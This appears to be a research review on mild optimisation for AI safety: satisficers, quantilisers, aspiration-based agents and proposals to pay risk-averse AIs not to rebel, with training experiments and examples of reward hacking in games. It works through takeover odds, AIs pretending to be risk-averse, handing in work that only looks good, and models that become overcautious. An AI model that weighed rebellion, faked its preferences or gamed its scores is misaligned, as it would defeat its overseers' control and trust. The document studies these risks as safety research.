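One of Armstrong's readers objected to the kind of gamble in the last row, which almost always produces nothing. The designer can exclude such gambles by requiring at least a 90% chance of nine or more paperclips, but seizing the factories still meets that requirement.

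### Rewriting itself as a maximiser

Armstrong argues that becoming a maximiser is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold, if it can change its own program. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected score, so putting one in charge gives an expected score at least as high as leaving the satisficer in charge, unless other agents penalise maximisers. If finding a good plan is hard and rewriting the program is easy, the satisficer may as well rewrite the program and leave the planning to the maximiser.

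The obvious reply is that a satisficer already on course to reach its threshold has no need to change. Armstrong responds that becoming a maximiser would itself satisfy the agent, while staying as it is might not. One reader supplied an example:

- Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss.
- If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips.
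- If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns them down.

Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she can reach her threshold only by becoming a maximiser.

Sally could avoid this by choosing a complete strategy before the toss, including a decision to turn down the nine, and sticking to it. She wouldn't have to rewrite herself, although in this game she would behave exactly like a maximiser. In games where several strategies reached her threshold, she could still choose any of them.

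Another reader thought Armstrong had defined satisficers badly, and that the score itself should stop rising at nine. Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximiser with a bounded score, so it would still keep checking endlessly, like the broom filling the cauldron. Requiring the expected score to stay above the threshold in future doesn't work well either. Armstrong suggests that the agent might blind itself or switch itself off after reaching the threshold, so that bad news couldn't lower its estimate.

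The title of Armstrong's essay is stronger than its general argument. Sally has a reason to become a maximiser, but a satisficer with other acceptable plans is merely indifferent to becoming one. That indifference may still cause trouble, because an agent that gets many chances to rewrite itself may eventually become a maximiser, and it will then usually have no reason to change back.

Researchers call a way of choosing "reflectively stable" if an agent that uses it would not replace it with another. Satisficing is not reflectively stable, because a satisficer would accept either remaining one or becoming a maximiser. Forbidding the agent to change its own program wouldn't fully solve the problem, since it could still build a separate maximiser to do the job.

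### Which acceptable plan?

Armstrong's other objection is that the threshold leaves the agent's behaviour undefined. Suppose an agent needs an expected score of 0.5 and can press a button that makes one paperclip, worth one point. Pressing the button is enough, but the agent would also reach the threshold if it first wrote an enormous novel, or sent out machines to turn the planet into cream cheese, and then pressed the button.

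Satisficing permits mild behaviour but does not ensure it. The threshold excludes plans that score too low, but it never excludes a plan for being too drastic. Which of the remaining plans the agent chooses depends on the rest of its program, such as the order in which it considers plans or how it breaks ties. A satisficer that considers small, familiar plans first will probably behave modestly, but mainly because of that search order.

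*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* proposes making thinking costly, so that the agent stops searching early. It compares the search for a plan to a machine that sells tickets, each with a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but cashes in only the best. If the best so far is x, another ticket improves it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. When each ticket costs c, a player who maximises winnings after costs should stop once

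x ≥ 1 − √(2c).

The player stops at 0.8 when the price is 0.02, and at 0.9 when it is 0.005. So a maximiser that pays for its search uses a threshold, much as Schmidtz's diner does.

Like other penalties for effort, this one fails if the agent can pass the work to something else. The agent then goes back to searching for the best plan. If it had a 1% chance of finding such a loophole at each step, it would have a 95% chance of finding one within 300 steps. The essay suggests that the penalty may partly prevent this failure, because an agent that accepts the first decent plan is less likely to search long enough to find the loophole.

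### When the target is out of reach

A threshold also has to be attainable. If no plan can reach it, the agent has an objective it cannot complete and never stops searching, even though the threshold was meant to end the search.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied this with a bandit problem in which each lever pays 0 or 1 with an unknown probability. Their agent gives each lever the value

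(share of past pulls) × (average reward − target)

and pulls the lever with the highest value. If one lever beats the target, its value is positive and a larger share of pulls makes it larger, so the agent tends to stay with it. If every lever falls short, all the values are negative, and the levers with few pulls look best because their shortfalls count for less. The agent therefore keeps returning to the levers it has neglected.

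Suppose two levers give a reward 90% and 50% of the time, and the target is 100%. The shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.5, so the two values balance when the agent has pulled the better lever five times as often as the worse one. The agent will keep choosing the worse lever about one time in six, however long it plays.

Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight levers, each with a random chance of giving a reward. They measured how much less reward the agent got than if it had always pulled the best lever. An earlier proof shows that this loss stays finite if the target lies between the average rewards of the best and second-best levers. With the target set at 1.0, the agent never stopped exploring and the loss grew at a constant rate. Letting the agent lower its target in response to its results reduced the loss, though the proof doesn't cover that version.

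Their adjustment can lower the target but can't raise it above its starting level. This matters for safety because some accounts of satisficing in people also let aspirations rise after success. An AI that raised its target whenever it reached one would pursue endless improvement, even though each target was finite.

### Do satisficers seek power?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* shows that a result similar to the theorems about power-seeking in optimal agents holds for a satisficer that chooses at random among all the options that reach its threshold. The theorems about optimal agents are therefore less of a reason to prefer satisficers than they might seem.

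Suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and then bring about either A or B. If only one of these three outcomes is acceptable, there are three equally simple versions of its goal, and two of them require it to stay on. If two outcomes are acceptable, there are again three versions:

| Acceptable outcomes | Chance that the agent stays on |
|---|---|
| Shutdown and A | 1/2 |
| Shutdown and B | 1/2 |
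| A and B | 1 |

The average chance of staying on is 2/3 whether one, two or all three outcomes are acceptable. So a lower threshold doesn't make the agent more likely to shut down, on average across the versions of its goal. If staying on led to 1,000 possible outcomes instead of two, the average chance of staying on would be 1,000 in 1,001.

The proof relies on "retargetability", meaning roughly that swapping the scores of two outcomes also swaps the agent's chances of choosing them. Any agent that chooses based only on expected scores and breaks ties evenly has this property, whether or not it picks the best option.

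Thorstad's objections to counting versions of a goal, and to treating shutdown as a single outcome, apply here too. The result also describes agents that can bring about whichever outcome they choose, so it is more relevant to capable planners than to clumsy ones. For example, a skilled Pac-Man player who picks a random ending to aim for will usually have to survive the first level, but a player who presses buttons at random usually dies early.

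Turner's argument suggests that one remedy is to bias the agent towards ordinary plans, regardless of how those plans score. Quantilisers have this bias.

### How a quantiliser chooses

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers while working at MIRI. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) presents them as a way to make satisficing precise. A quantiliser chooses in four steps:

1. It starts with a distribution of plans that the designer trusts, such as the plans a person might follow, each with the probability that a person would choose it.
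2. It ranks the plans by expected score.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the total probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

With q = 0.1, the agent chooses from the best tenth of what a person might do. With q = 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it comes to choose the highest-scoring plan that a person might conceivably follow.

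The main advantage is a limit on harm that the designer forgot to include in the score. Let p(a) be the trusted probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. Discarding the other plans and rescaling the rest divides each remaining probability by q. A plan on the borderline may keep only part of its probability, and the discarded plans have none. So for every plan,

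Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the hidden harm of plan a, which is never below zero. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the plans gives

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution.

Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is harmful and q is 0.1. The chance that the quantiliser picks a harmful plan is at most 0.001/0.1, or 1%. It reaches 1% only if every harmful plan is in the top tenth. A maximiser would be certain to pick a harmful plan if the highest-scoring plan were harmful.

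The next table shows what a designer gains and risks by lowering q in this example, assuming that the scores of the trusted plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| q | Average score | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first reduction. After that, the score rises by less each time, while the possible harm keeps multiplying by ten.

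Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm can achieve a higher expected score. If the agent may not make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally, it maximises its expected score by making the highest-scoring plans as likely as that limit allows and dropping the rest, which is what a quantiliser does.

The bound also answers much of Armstrong's objection. Building a maximiser may be a good way to reach a threshold, but a quantiliser will rarely do it unless people often would. If one trusted plan in a million hands control to a maximiser, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has at most a one in 100,000 chance of choosing such a plan. Turner's result still applies if the trusted distribution gives every option the same probability, so the protection comes from the trusted distribution, not the randomness.

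### Where the bound fails

The bound is a multiple of the risk in the trusted distribution. If a person has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a tenfold bound limits the agent's chance to 1%, which offers little reassurance. The designer also has to know the distribution well enough to use it, including how often people do very unusual things.

The proof assumes that the part of value missing from the score can only be harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without this assumption. Suppose a tenth of the trusted plans each do 9 points of hidden harm and the rest each do 1 point of hidden good. The average hidden effect is zero, so the trusted distribution looks harmless. But if the harmful tenth has the highest scores, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 will always choose from it and do 9 points of harm.

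Carey proves that the best method depends on whether hidden benefits and harms are limited. If only the benefits are limited, quantilisers offer the best guarantee. If only the harms are limited, either maximising the score or imitating people does better than quantilising. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

Quantilisers are also weak when choices are repeated. Suppose a disaster requires ten risky steps in a row, and a person has a one in ten chance of taking each step. The person will take all ten only one time in ten billion. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately may take every one of them, because the risky option could make up the whole of its top tenth at each step. Ranking complete ten-step plans would restore the bound, keeping the chance at one in a billion or less. But with ten options per step there are ten billion plans to rank, and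 the number grows tenfold with each extra step.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a non-maximising agent for cases where the reward signal is wrong in some states of the world. A maximiser may find one of these broken states with a very high false reward and stay there. The paper's agent instead visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ. If δ is too high, most of the remaining states may be broken, and if it is too low, the agent accepts poor ones. In the simplest setting, the δ that gives the lowest guaranteed limit on the agent's loss is one minus the square root of the share of broken states, or 0.9 if one state in 100 is broken. That limit approaches zero as broken states become rarer.

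Carey tested quantilisers on three tasks with flawed scores:

- **A car between two hills** had to reach a finish line, but its score rewarded being far to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill.
- **A hopping robot** had to move forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward. The maximiser leaned until it fell over.
- **A pinball player** could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The maximiser did so.

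The quantilisers, which learned by imitating the highest-scoring human attempts, did better than the maximisers by the designer's true standard in all three tasks. But only the quantiliser with q = 0.01 on the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation, and the quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two tasks. Carey's guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory didn't predict where the method would help most.

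It is also unclear how to build a quantiliser from a modern AI system. One of the people behind Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs called training a quantiliser an open problem in a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter. Imitating the best human attempts works for small games, but it only approximates the distribution in the proof, and the bound doesn't cover the approximation error.

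### Aiming for a range

A satisficer's threshold sets no upper limit, so a trillion paperclips is as acceptable as ten. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) instead give the agent a target range. The target can cover several quantities at once. For example, the agent might aim to buy ten apples or oranges in total for no more than one euro each. The paper is part of a project on "aspiration-based" agents, which co-author Jobst Heitzig leads.

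The agent has to turn a target for the whole job into a target for each step. It first works backwards from the end of the job to find the lowest and highest totals it could expect from every state. It then adjusts its target as events unfold.

Suppose a robot should gather ten apples on average. If it goes to the orchard, it can expect between 6 and 10 apples in the rain and between 10 and 30 in the sun, depending on how hard it works. Rain and sun are equally likely, so before it knows the weather it can aim for any average between 8 and 20. Its target of 10 is a sixth of the way up that range. It therefore aims a sixth of the way up whichever range it ends up with:

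| Weather | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 6 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Sun | 10 | 30 | 13.33 |
| Average | 8 | 20 | 10 |

If the original target is a range, say 9 to 11, the robot centres a range of the same width on each new target and narrows it where part of it is out of reach. In the rain, the range of 5.67 to 7.67 narrows to 6 to 7.33. In the sun, the range of 12.33 to 14.33 needs no change. The lower ends of the two final ranges average 9.17 and the upper ends average 10.83, both within the original range.

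The robot can also consider actions that miss the target if it balances them with others. If it could gather at most 6 apples in a nearby garden, it could go there one time in three, otherwise go to the orchard with a target of 12, and still average 10 apples. This flexibility lets the designer add other reasons for choosing one action over another.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will fall within the target if the target was attainable at the start. The proof requires that the agent's model of the world is correct, that the number of states is finite, and that the agent never returns to an earlier state. Including the time in the description of each state ensures that the agent never returns to an earlier one.

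The guarantee covers only averages, so an agent told to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature could meet its target by choosing at random between an ice age and runaway heating. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest further criteria for choosing actions, such as keeping the results from varying widely and staying close to what people usually do. They also suggest avoiding states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable, whether deliberately or through a malfunction. Because these criteria depend on more than the score, the designer can use them to counter the tendency that Turner describes.

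The criteria can go wrong if the agent pursues them too hard. Heitzig's project considered an agent that had a week to gather 14 apples and could take up to six a day. One simple penalty for extreme choices led it to take six apples on each of the first two days. A similar penalty led it to do nothing for four days and then rush at the end. The researchers recommend that the agent choose partly at random, with lower-penalty actions more likely, instead of always taking the action with the lowest penalty.

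The published tests concern speed more than safety. The method needs a small set of reference strategies that mark out what is possible, and Dima and colleagues tested how long it takes to find them in randomly generated worlds with two actions per step. The average number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities in the target, though they couldn't prove it always does. They also report promising early results with reinforcement learning when the target has only one quantity. These results don't show how an aspiration-based agent would behave in a realistic job.

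An aspiration-based agent becomes a kind of satisficer if the top of its range is the highest total it could achieve. Even then, its range may narrow as it works and later exclude the maximum. Unlike a quantiliser, the agent doesn't need a trusted distribution of plans, although it can use one as an extra criterion.

A target range would stop the robot from building a machine that gathers as many apples as possible, because the expected total would be far too high. But the range limits only the number of apples. The robot could still build a vast machine that gathers exactly ten, unless the designer also set a target for resources or added a criterion that counted against building it.

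## Preferences that a modest amount can satisfy

A designer could make extra resources worth less and less to the agent, whatever its goal, instead of setting a target for resources. Bostrom distinguishes satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely, from insatiable ones, for which more resources are always better.

Salamon's talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, describes an AI that values copies of a certain genome, up to a maximum of n. If a trillionth of the universe is enough for n copies, the AI prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If n copies would fill the universe, it prefers the gamble. The AI values the same thing up to a limit in both cases, but only in the first can it get close to that limit with a small part of the universe.

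If n is far more than the universe could hold, the AI might care mainly about the remote chance that unknown physics would make room for more. It would then want resources for experiments, but doubling its share of the universe wouldn't double its chance of a discovery. Salamon therefore thinks even this AI might value extra resources less as it gained more of them.

### Several set points at once

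The human body keeps its temperature and blood sugar close to set points, which biologists call homeostasis. Levels that are too high or too low are harmful. The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas and colleagues argue for giving AI agents several goals of this kind instead of one quantity to maximise. They have also tested language models on tasks with such goals.

Suppose an agent looks after stores of food and water, each with a set point of 10, and its score is

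−(food − 10)² − (water − 10)².

With 9 units of food and 6 of water, the score is −1 − 16, or −17. Another unit of water would raise it by 7 and another unit of food by only 1, so the agent fetches water first. Because each gap from 10 is squared, the agent gives priority to whichever store is furthest below 10, and a surplus of food can't make up for a lack of water. Once both stores hold 10, one more unit of either lowers the score.

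A homeostatic agent that maximises this score over a long future could still plan decades ahead, gathering spare pumps and guarding its stores. The designer can add set points for the money, energy or machinery the agent holds, so that building a vast machine to gather ten apples would lower its score. But the agent might get round these by having someone else hold the machinery, and set points cover only the things the designer thought to include.

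### Paying an AI not to rebel

An agent that values extra resources very little should also be easy to bargain with. Salamon imagines an AI that is confined to a computer and can either cooperate for a small, certain reward or try to escape, with an 80% chance of taking over the universe. It cooperates if the reward is worth more than 80% as much to it as the universe.

*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) suggests that if nobody can make AIs reliably safe, developers could build ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy. Shulman's later conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, argues that most goals make an agent risk-averse about resources anyway, with a narrow class of exceptions. One exception is an AI that gets one point for every paperclip, however many it makes, if each extra unit of resources makes as many paperclips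 as the last.

In June 2026 the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed training AIs to be risk-averse, in the Forethought paper on risk-averse AIs. Developers would still try to give an AI good goals. Risk aversion would be a fallback in case they failed, since an AI with bad goals might accept a modest salary instead of gambling on a takeover. Its utility would be

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

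where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α determines how risk-averse it is. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion.

Thornley and MacAskill use α = 0.01. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and failure leaves the AI with nothing. Controlling everything is worth almost exactly 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. The AI could instead cooperate for a payment of x dollars, which it thinks people have a 51% chance of honouring. Cooperation is better if

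0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

Rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has the same present value.

In general, if the AI estimates a chance q of being paid and a chance p of a successful takeover, the payment must exceed (1/α) × ln(q/(q − p)). The next table compares a risk-neutral AI, which values every extra unit of resources equally, with two AIs that have different values of α.

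| Chance of payment | Chance of takeover | Offer needed, α = 0.01 | Offer needed, α = 0.000001 | Offer a risk-neutral AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $82 | $0.8 million | 56% of the universe |
| 51% | 50% | $394 | $3.9 million | 98% of the universe |
| 95% | 90% | $295 | $2.9 million | 95% of the universe |
| 90% | 95% | No offer works | No offer works | No offer works |

The AI in the fourth column has an α 10,000 times smaller. It is nearly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it behaves much like a risk-neutral AI when the stakes are low. The $3.9 million comes to about $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for a very capable AI's work. The developer therefore has a wide range of values of α to aim for.

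Making α too large encourages petty theft. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperating 0.50. With α = 0.1, stealing has 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so the AI steals.

The formula also keeps the AI's attitude to risk constant as it gets richer. Adding k dollars to every outcome multiplies e^(−αw) by the same factor, e^(−αk), so the AI ranks its options the same way. Trainers can therefore judge each choice without knowing how much the AI already has or expects to earn. Thornley and MacAskill also expect a reflective AI to keep these preferences because it already maximises expected utility, unlike the satisficer, which may as well become a maximiser.

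### When the AI is nearly sure of winning

The scheme fails in the last row of the table. However large the payment, its expected utility can't exceed q, so an AI that thinks a successful takeover is more likely than payment will rebel. An AI certain of receiving $800 would have an expected utility of 0.9997 and would rebel only if its chance of success were higher. But a much more powerful AI might have such a chance, and AIs have good reason to doubt promises from developers who control nearly everything they see.

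Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit. They hope to make deals with earlier AIs, which would be less confident that a takeover would succeed because any apparent opportunity might be a test. Those AIs could reveal that they have bad goals or help align their successors. Critics worry that payments might only delay a takeover until it is more likely to succeed. That seems right if developers gain nothing but time, so the proposal depends on getting useful safety research from the AIs while they will still accept a deal.

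Much of that research is hard to check, and an AI working only for money could hand in work that only looks good. Developers could delay payment until they can tell whether the work was sound. With the 51% and 50% chances above, a payment due in five years would have to be about $633 instead of $394. This works only if the developers can eventually judge the work and the AI believes they will still pay when they no longer need its help.

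Outsiders could also try to bribe the AI. If the AI trusted them less, offering more money wouldn't help, because an AI with α = 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of any sum, however large.

### Risk aversion and good goals

The utility function has an upper limit but no lower one. Starting from zero wealth with α = 0.01, no gain can raise utility by more than 1, but a $500 loss lowers it by about 147. The AI would therefore turn down a 99% chance of controlling everything if it came with a 1% chance of losing $500.

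This kind of risk aversion could be dangerous in an AI that cared only about human welfare. If welfare rose in proportion to resources, the AI would be as risk-averse about welfare as about resources. It might refuse to do something almost certain to help people enormously because doing so slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. Thornley and MacAskill consider that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. They advise companies not to combine such risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare. They think it fits better with an AI that follows instructions within fixed rules.

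Paying the AI would reduce the problem, because it could spend its wages on making a catastrophe less severe. If it thought it had more than a 50% chance of receiving and using its wages in a catastrophe, it would accept instructions that doubled the overall risk of catastrophe. If it put that chance above 90%, it would accept a tenfold increase. But if the original risk were tiny, a useful instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would need to be more than 99.9% sure of receiving and using its wages.

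Critics also object that risk aversion conflicts with some kinds of work, since an AI that runs a company or tries to coordinate a slowdown in AI development has to take chances with resources. Thornley and MacAskill want the AI to be risk-averse only about its own wealth, and compare it to a hedge-fund trader whose bonus encourages them to take risks with the fund's money. This answers the objection for an AI that works for pay. It is less convincing for an AI that wants to do good for its own sake, since that AI would want money for the good that money can do.

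### Training AIs to be risk-averse

During training, developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that it will be just as cautious when the stakes are enormous.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to higher ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on imaginary gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on imaginary prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The untrained model chose the safe "cooperate" option about 2% of the time. This rose to about 70% after training on worked examples, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran. Caution did carry over, but the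 best versions still took the risky option about a third of the time, which Zhang and colleagues consider too unreliable for a safeguard.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing a character to the model instead of giving it examples of gambles. They wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and put each one in the prompt of a copy of the model. They then trained a second copy, without the constitution in its prompt, to respond as the first would to 960 everyday decisions under uncertainty, none of which had the format of the test questions. The table shows how often each model chose the cooperative option with the constitution that worked best for it.

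| Model | Before training | After training | With the constitution in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% |

All four models could play the character when prompted, but only the Gemma models fully learned it. Describing what the AI is like worked better than giving it procedures to follow, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

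The model's choices also depended heavily on the format of the question. After training, Qwen3.8-27B cooperated in only 39% of the standard questions. But when Dhoot and colleagues embedded the decision in a larger task, had the model act through a software tool, replaced the numbers with words or let it divide a budget, it made the risk-averse choice 95% of the time on average. Its low score on the standard test may therefore understate what it learned. But because its caution varies so much with the format, these results are a poor basis for predicting what it would do with a real opportunity to seize power.

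The trained Gemma-4-31B was the most cooperative model and also the most clearly over-cautious. On questions where the right choice was a favourable gamble rather than a smaller, safer payoff, its score fell from 82% to 61.5%. When it could invest any share of a budget in a favourable gamble, it always invested nothing. It became much more careful with computing time, but not with human lives.

All four models also became more likely to prefer an immediate reward to a larger one later, with the rate rising from 7% to 36% in Gemma-4-31B. A shorter time horizon might make an AI safer, but this change was unintended. Other side effects, such as changes in the models' stated interest in power, were smaller and less consistent.

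Ordinary training may already make models more cautious. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. They warn that such training can discourage worthwhile risks. Their result doesn't show that a model would turn down a chance to take over, because caution in economic tasks may not reflect the model's own preferences.

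Thornley, who worked on both training experiments, and MacAskill recommend that developers use real prizes, because a capable AI could probably tell if an offer was fake. A developer might offer an AI a choice between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing, train it to make the risk-averse choice, then pay out and let it spend the money, subject to safety checks. But an AI that already had ambitious goals could pretend to be risk-averse until it had a real chance to take over. Thornley and MacAskill hope that risk aversion is simple enough to form before an AI learns to pretend.

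### Satisfying the cheap preferences an AI already has

Redwood Research's proposal starts with whatever preferences training happens to produce. For example, an AI might have learned to want high scores from its graders, which developers could easily provide. Hunger is a similar motive in people. It is compatible with being a good person, though it isn't a moral motive, and most people would steal only if they had no honest way to eat.

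The developer first has to find out how much is enough:

1. Choose a typical task and a neutral outcome that the AI gets if the developer catches it undermining human control.
2. Choose how satisfied the AI should be, for example 99%.
3. Look for a payment that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
4. Repeat this for different tasks, and then give the AI the right payment throughout its working life unless the developer catches it misbehaving.

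The reward might be a donation, or a perfect score that the developer uses to train a copy nobody will deploy. If the AI has only preferences that a modest amount can satisfy, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is higher than 0.99 times its confidence that it will receive the reward. An AI that was 95% confident would need a chance of about 94%. This threshold is about the same as for risk-averse AIs, and a superintelligence's chance of success might well exceed it.

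The main benefit of satisfying these preferences could be better work. An AI that wants high scores has a reason to make flawed safety research look good. If it will get the high score anyway, its wish to help might have more influence over what it does. The AI would also be harder for an outsider to bribe.

But if an AI's motives are 90% modest and 10% ambitious, satisfying the modest ones may leave nearly everything it does driven by the ambitious ones. The modest preferences would still restrain it somewhat, because the AI would lose its payments if caught misbehaving. Redwood Research accepts that developers would sometimes do better to leave the modest preferences unsatisfied. To know which case applies, developers would have to show that the AI has almost no ambitious motives, which is much harder than finding a few modest ones.

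Some preferences only look easy to satisfy. An AI might want high scores because they shape the model the company will deploy, in which case a score that didn't affect that model wouldn't satisfy it. A satisfied AI might also become lazy. Training could restore its effort, but it might also teach it to want more, so that the amount that once satisfied it no longer did.

Redwood Research asked Claude 4.6 Opus about its preferences and offered it a choice between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. Claude generally denied having preferences of this kind. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it declined to choose. Two conversations can't show whether the denials were accurate, but they suggest that finding the right thing to offer could be difficult.

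### Losing early warnings

An AI that wants more than it is getting may try something reckless and fail, which would alert its developers and give researchers a real case to study. Both proposals would make such failures, and the evidence they provide, rarer. Redwood Research adds that developers who tolerate harmless quirks might mistake serious misbehaviour for another quirk, or assume too readily that a payment had dealt with the cause.

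Waiting for AIs to rebel and fail is a dangerous way to find out which ones have bad goals, because a rebellion might succeed. Supporters of risk aversion suggest paying AIs to reveal their goals instead. Someone could give an AI $100 and say that spending it on anything except a named charity will count as proof of bad goals. If the AI buys something else, it has revealed what it wants with less harm than a failed takeover would cause. But an AI that expected to lose its future wages by revealing its goals would probably donate the money, so developers would have to promise to keep paying it even if it revealed bad goals.

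## What open-ended reinforcement learning has shown

The tests of risk-averse models used imaginary situations, but researchers have also trained agents on rewards or supplies of tasks that never run out. The best-known examples from before 2025 took place in video games and simulations, while more recent work uses coding agents that rewrite their own programs. Most of these agents became more capable, but several also got stuck or exploited the way they were scored. There is little sign of hoarding, though few of the agents had anything they could hoard.

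### Playing games out of curiosity

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents' only reward was their error in predicting what they would see next. The study recorded game scores but didn't use them for training. It also removed the signal that a game had ended, so an agent could expect more reward after "game over".

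One version of the agent outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. Another reached 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., found secret rooms, and defeated bosses. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play because the points had little to do with novelty. The researchers suspect that curiosity works well in games because designers lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the results may not carry over to environments that weren't designed to be interesting.

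When a curiosity-driven agent controlled both paddles in Pong, it had no reason to win a point, and its rallies grew so long that they broke the game's software.

The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. This looks like self-preservation, but death never ended their reward, so the experiments don't show whether a curious agent would resist a shutdown that ended it.

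### Captured by noise

The same researchers built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and let the agent switch it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently with enough training. The common claim that a curious agent will watch static forever therefore overstates what happened in this experiment, though these agents also had an ordinary reward to draw them away.

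*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports an unintended version of the problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms, collects keys and avoids deadly obstacles. The game was set to sometimes repeat the agent's last action at random, so that agents couldn't just memorise a route. An agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary.

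Their alternative uses a network with fixed, random settings to turn each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers, and its error is the agent's reward. The error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar. Randomness in what happens next doesn't matter, because the numbers depend only on the current screen.

| Player | Average score in Montezuma's Revenge |
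|---|---|
| Agent rewarded for errors in predicting what comes next | 400 |
| Agent with no curiosity reward | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Agent using the random network | 8,152 |

All three agents also received the game's own points. The first and last differed only in what they had to predict. Because of this small difference in how curiosity was defined, one got stuck and the other beat the average human.

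The new method didn't fully solve the problem, because a screen that keeps showing new random images stays unfamiliar. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent carried a television through a maze and could watch it at any time, and its curiosity reward was highest when it watched. Rewarding only new kinds of surprise reduced the distraction, but Hou and colleagues still described robust exploration despite noise as an open problem in 2025.

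### Dancing with skulls

Once the agent with the random network had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent had seldom experienced them.

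The reward setup probably contributed, because the agent's expected game points stopped at "game over" but its expected curiosity reward continued into the next game. The researchers chose this because a player whose curiosity ended at "game over" might never attempt a risky jump towards a secret room.

They also trained agents whose curiosity reward stopped at "game over", which provides one of the few comparisons of a longer and a shorter horizon in the same game. When curiosity was the only reward, the agents whose reward continued past "game over" explored more rooms, and one run reached 21. When the game's points counted too, these agents still explored more rooms but scored about the same. Raising the discount factor for curiosity from 0.99 to 0.999, which made it more far-sighted, lowered the score.

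The game was also a small test of whether the agent would save resources. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut and save the keys. The agent rarely did this, because opening a door brought an immediate reward. The theorems about gathering resources describe agents that plan well, but this agent didn't plan far enough ahead.

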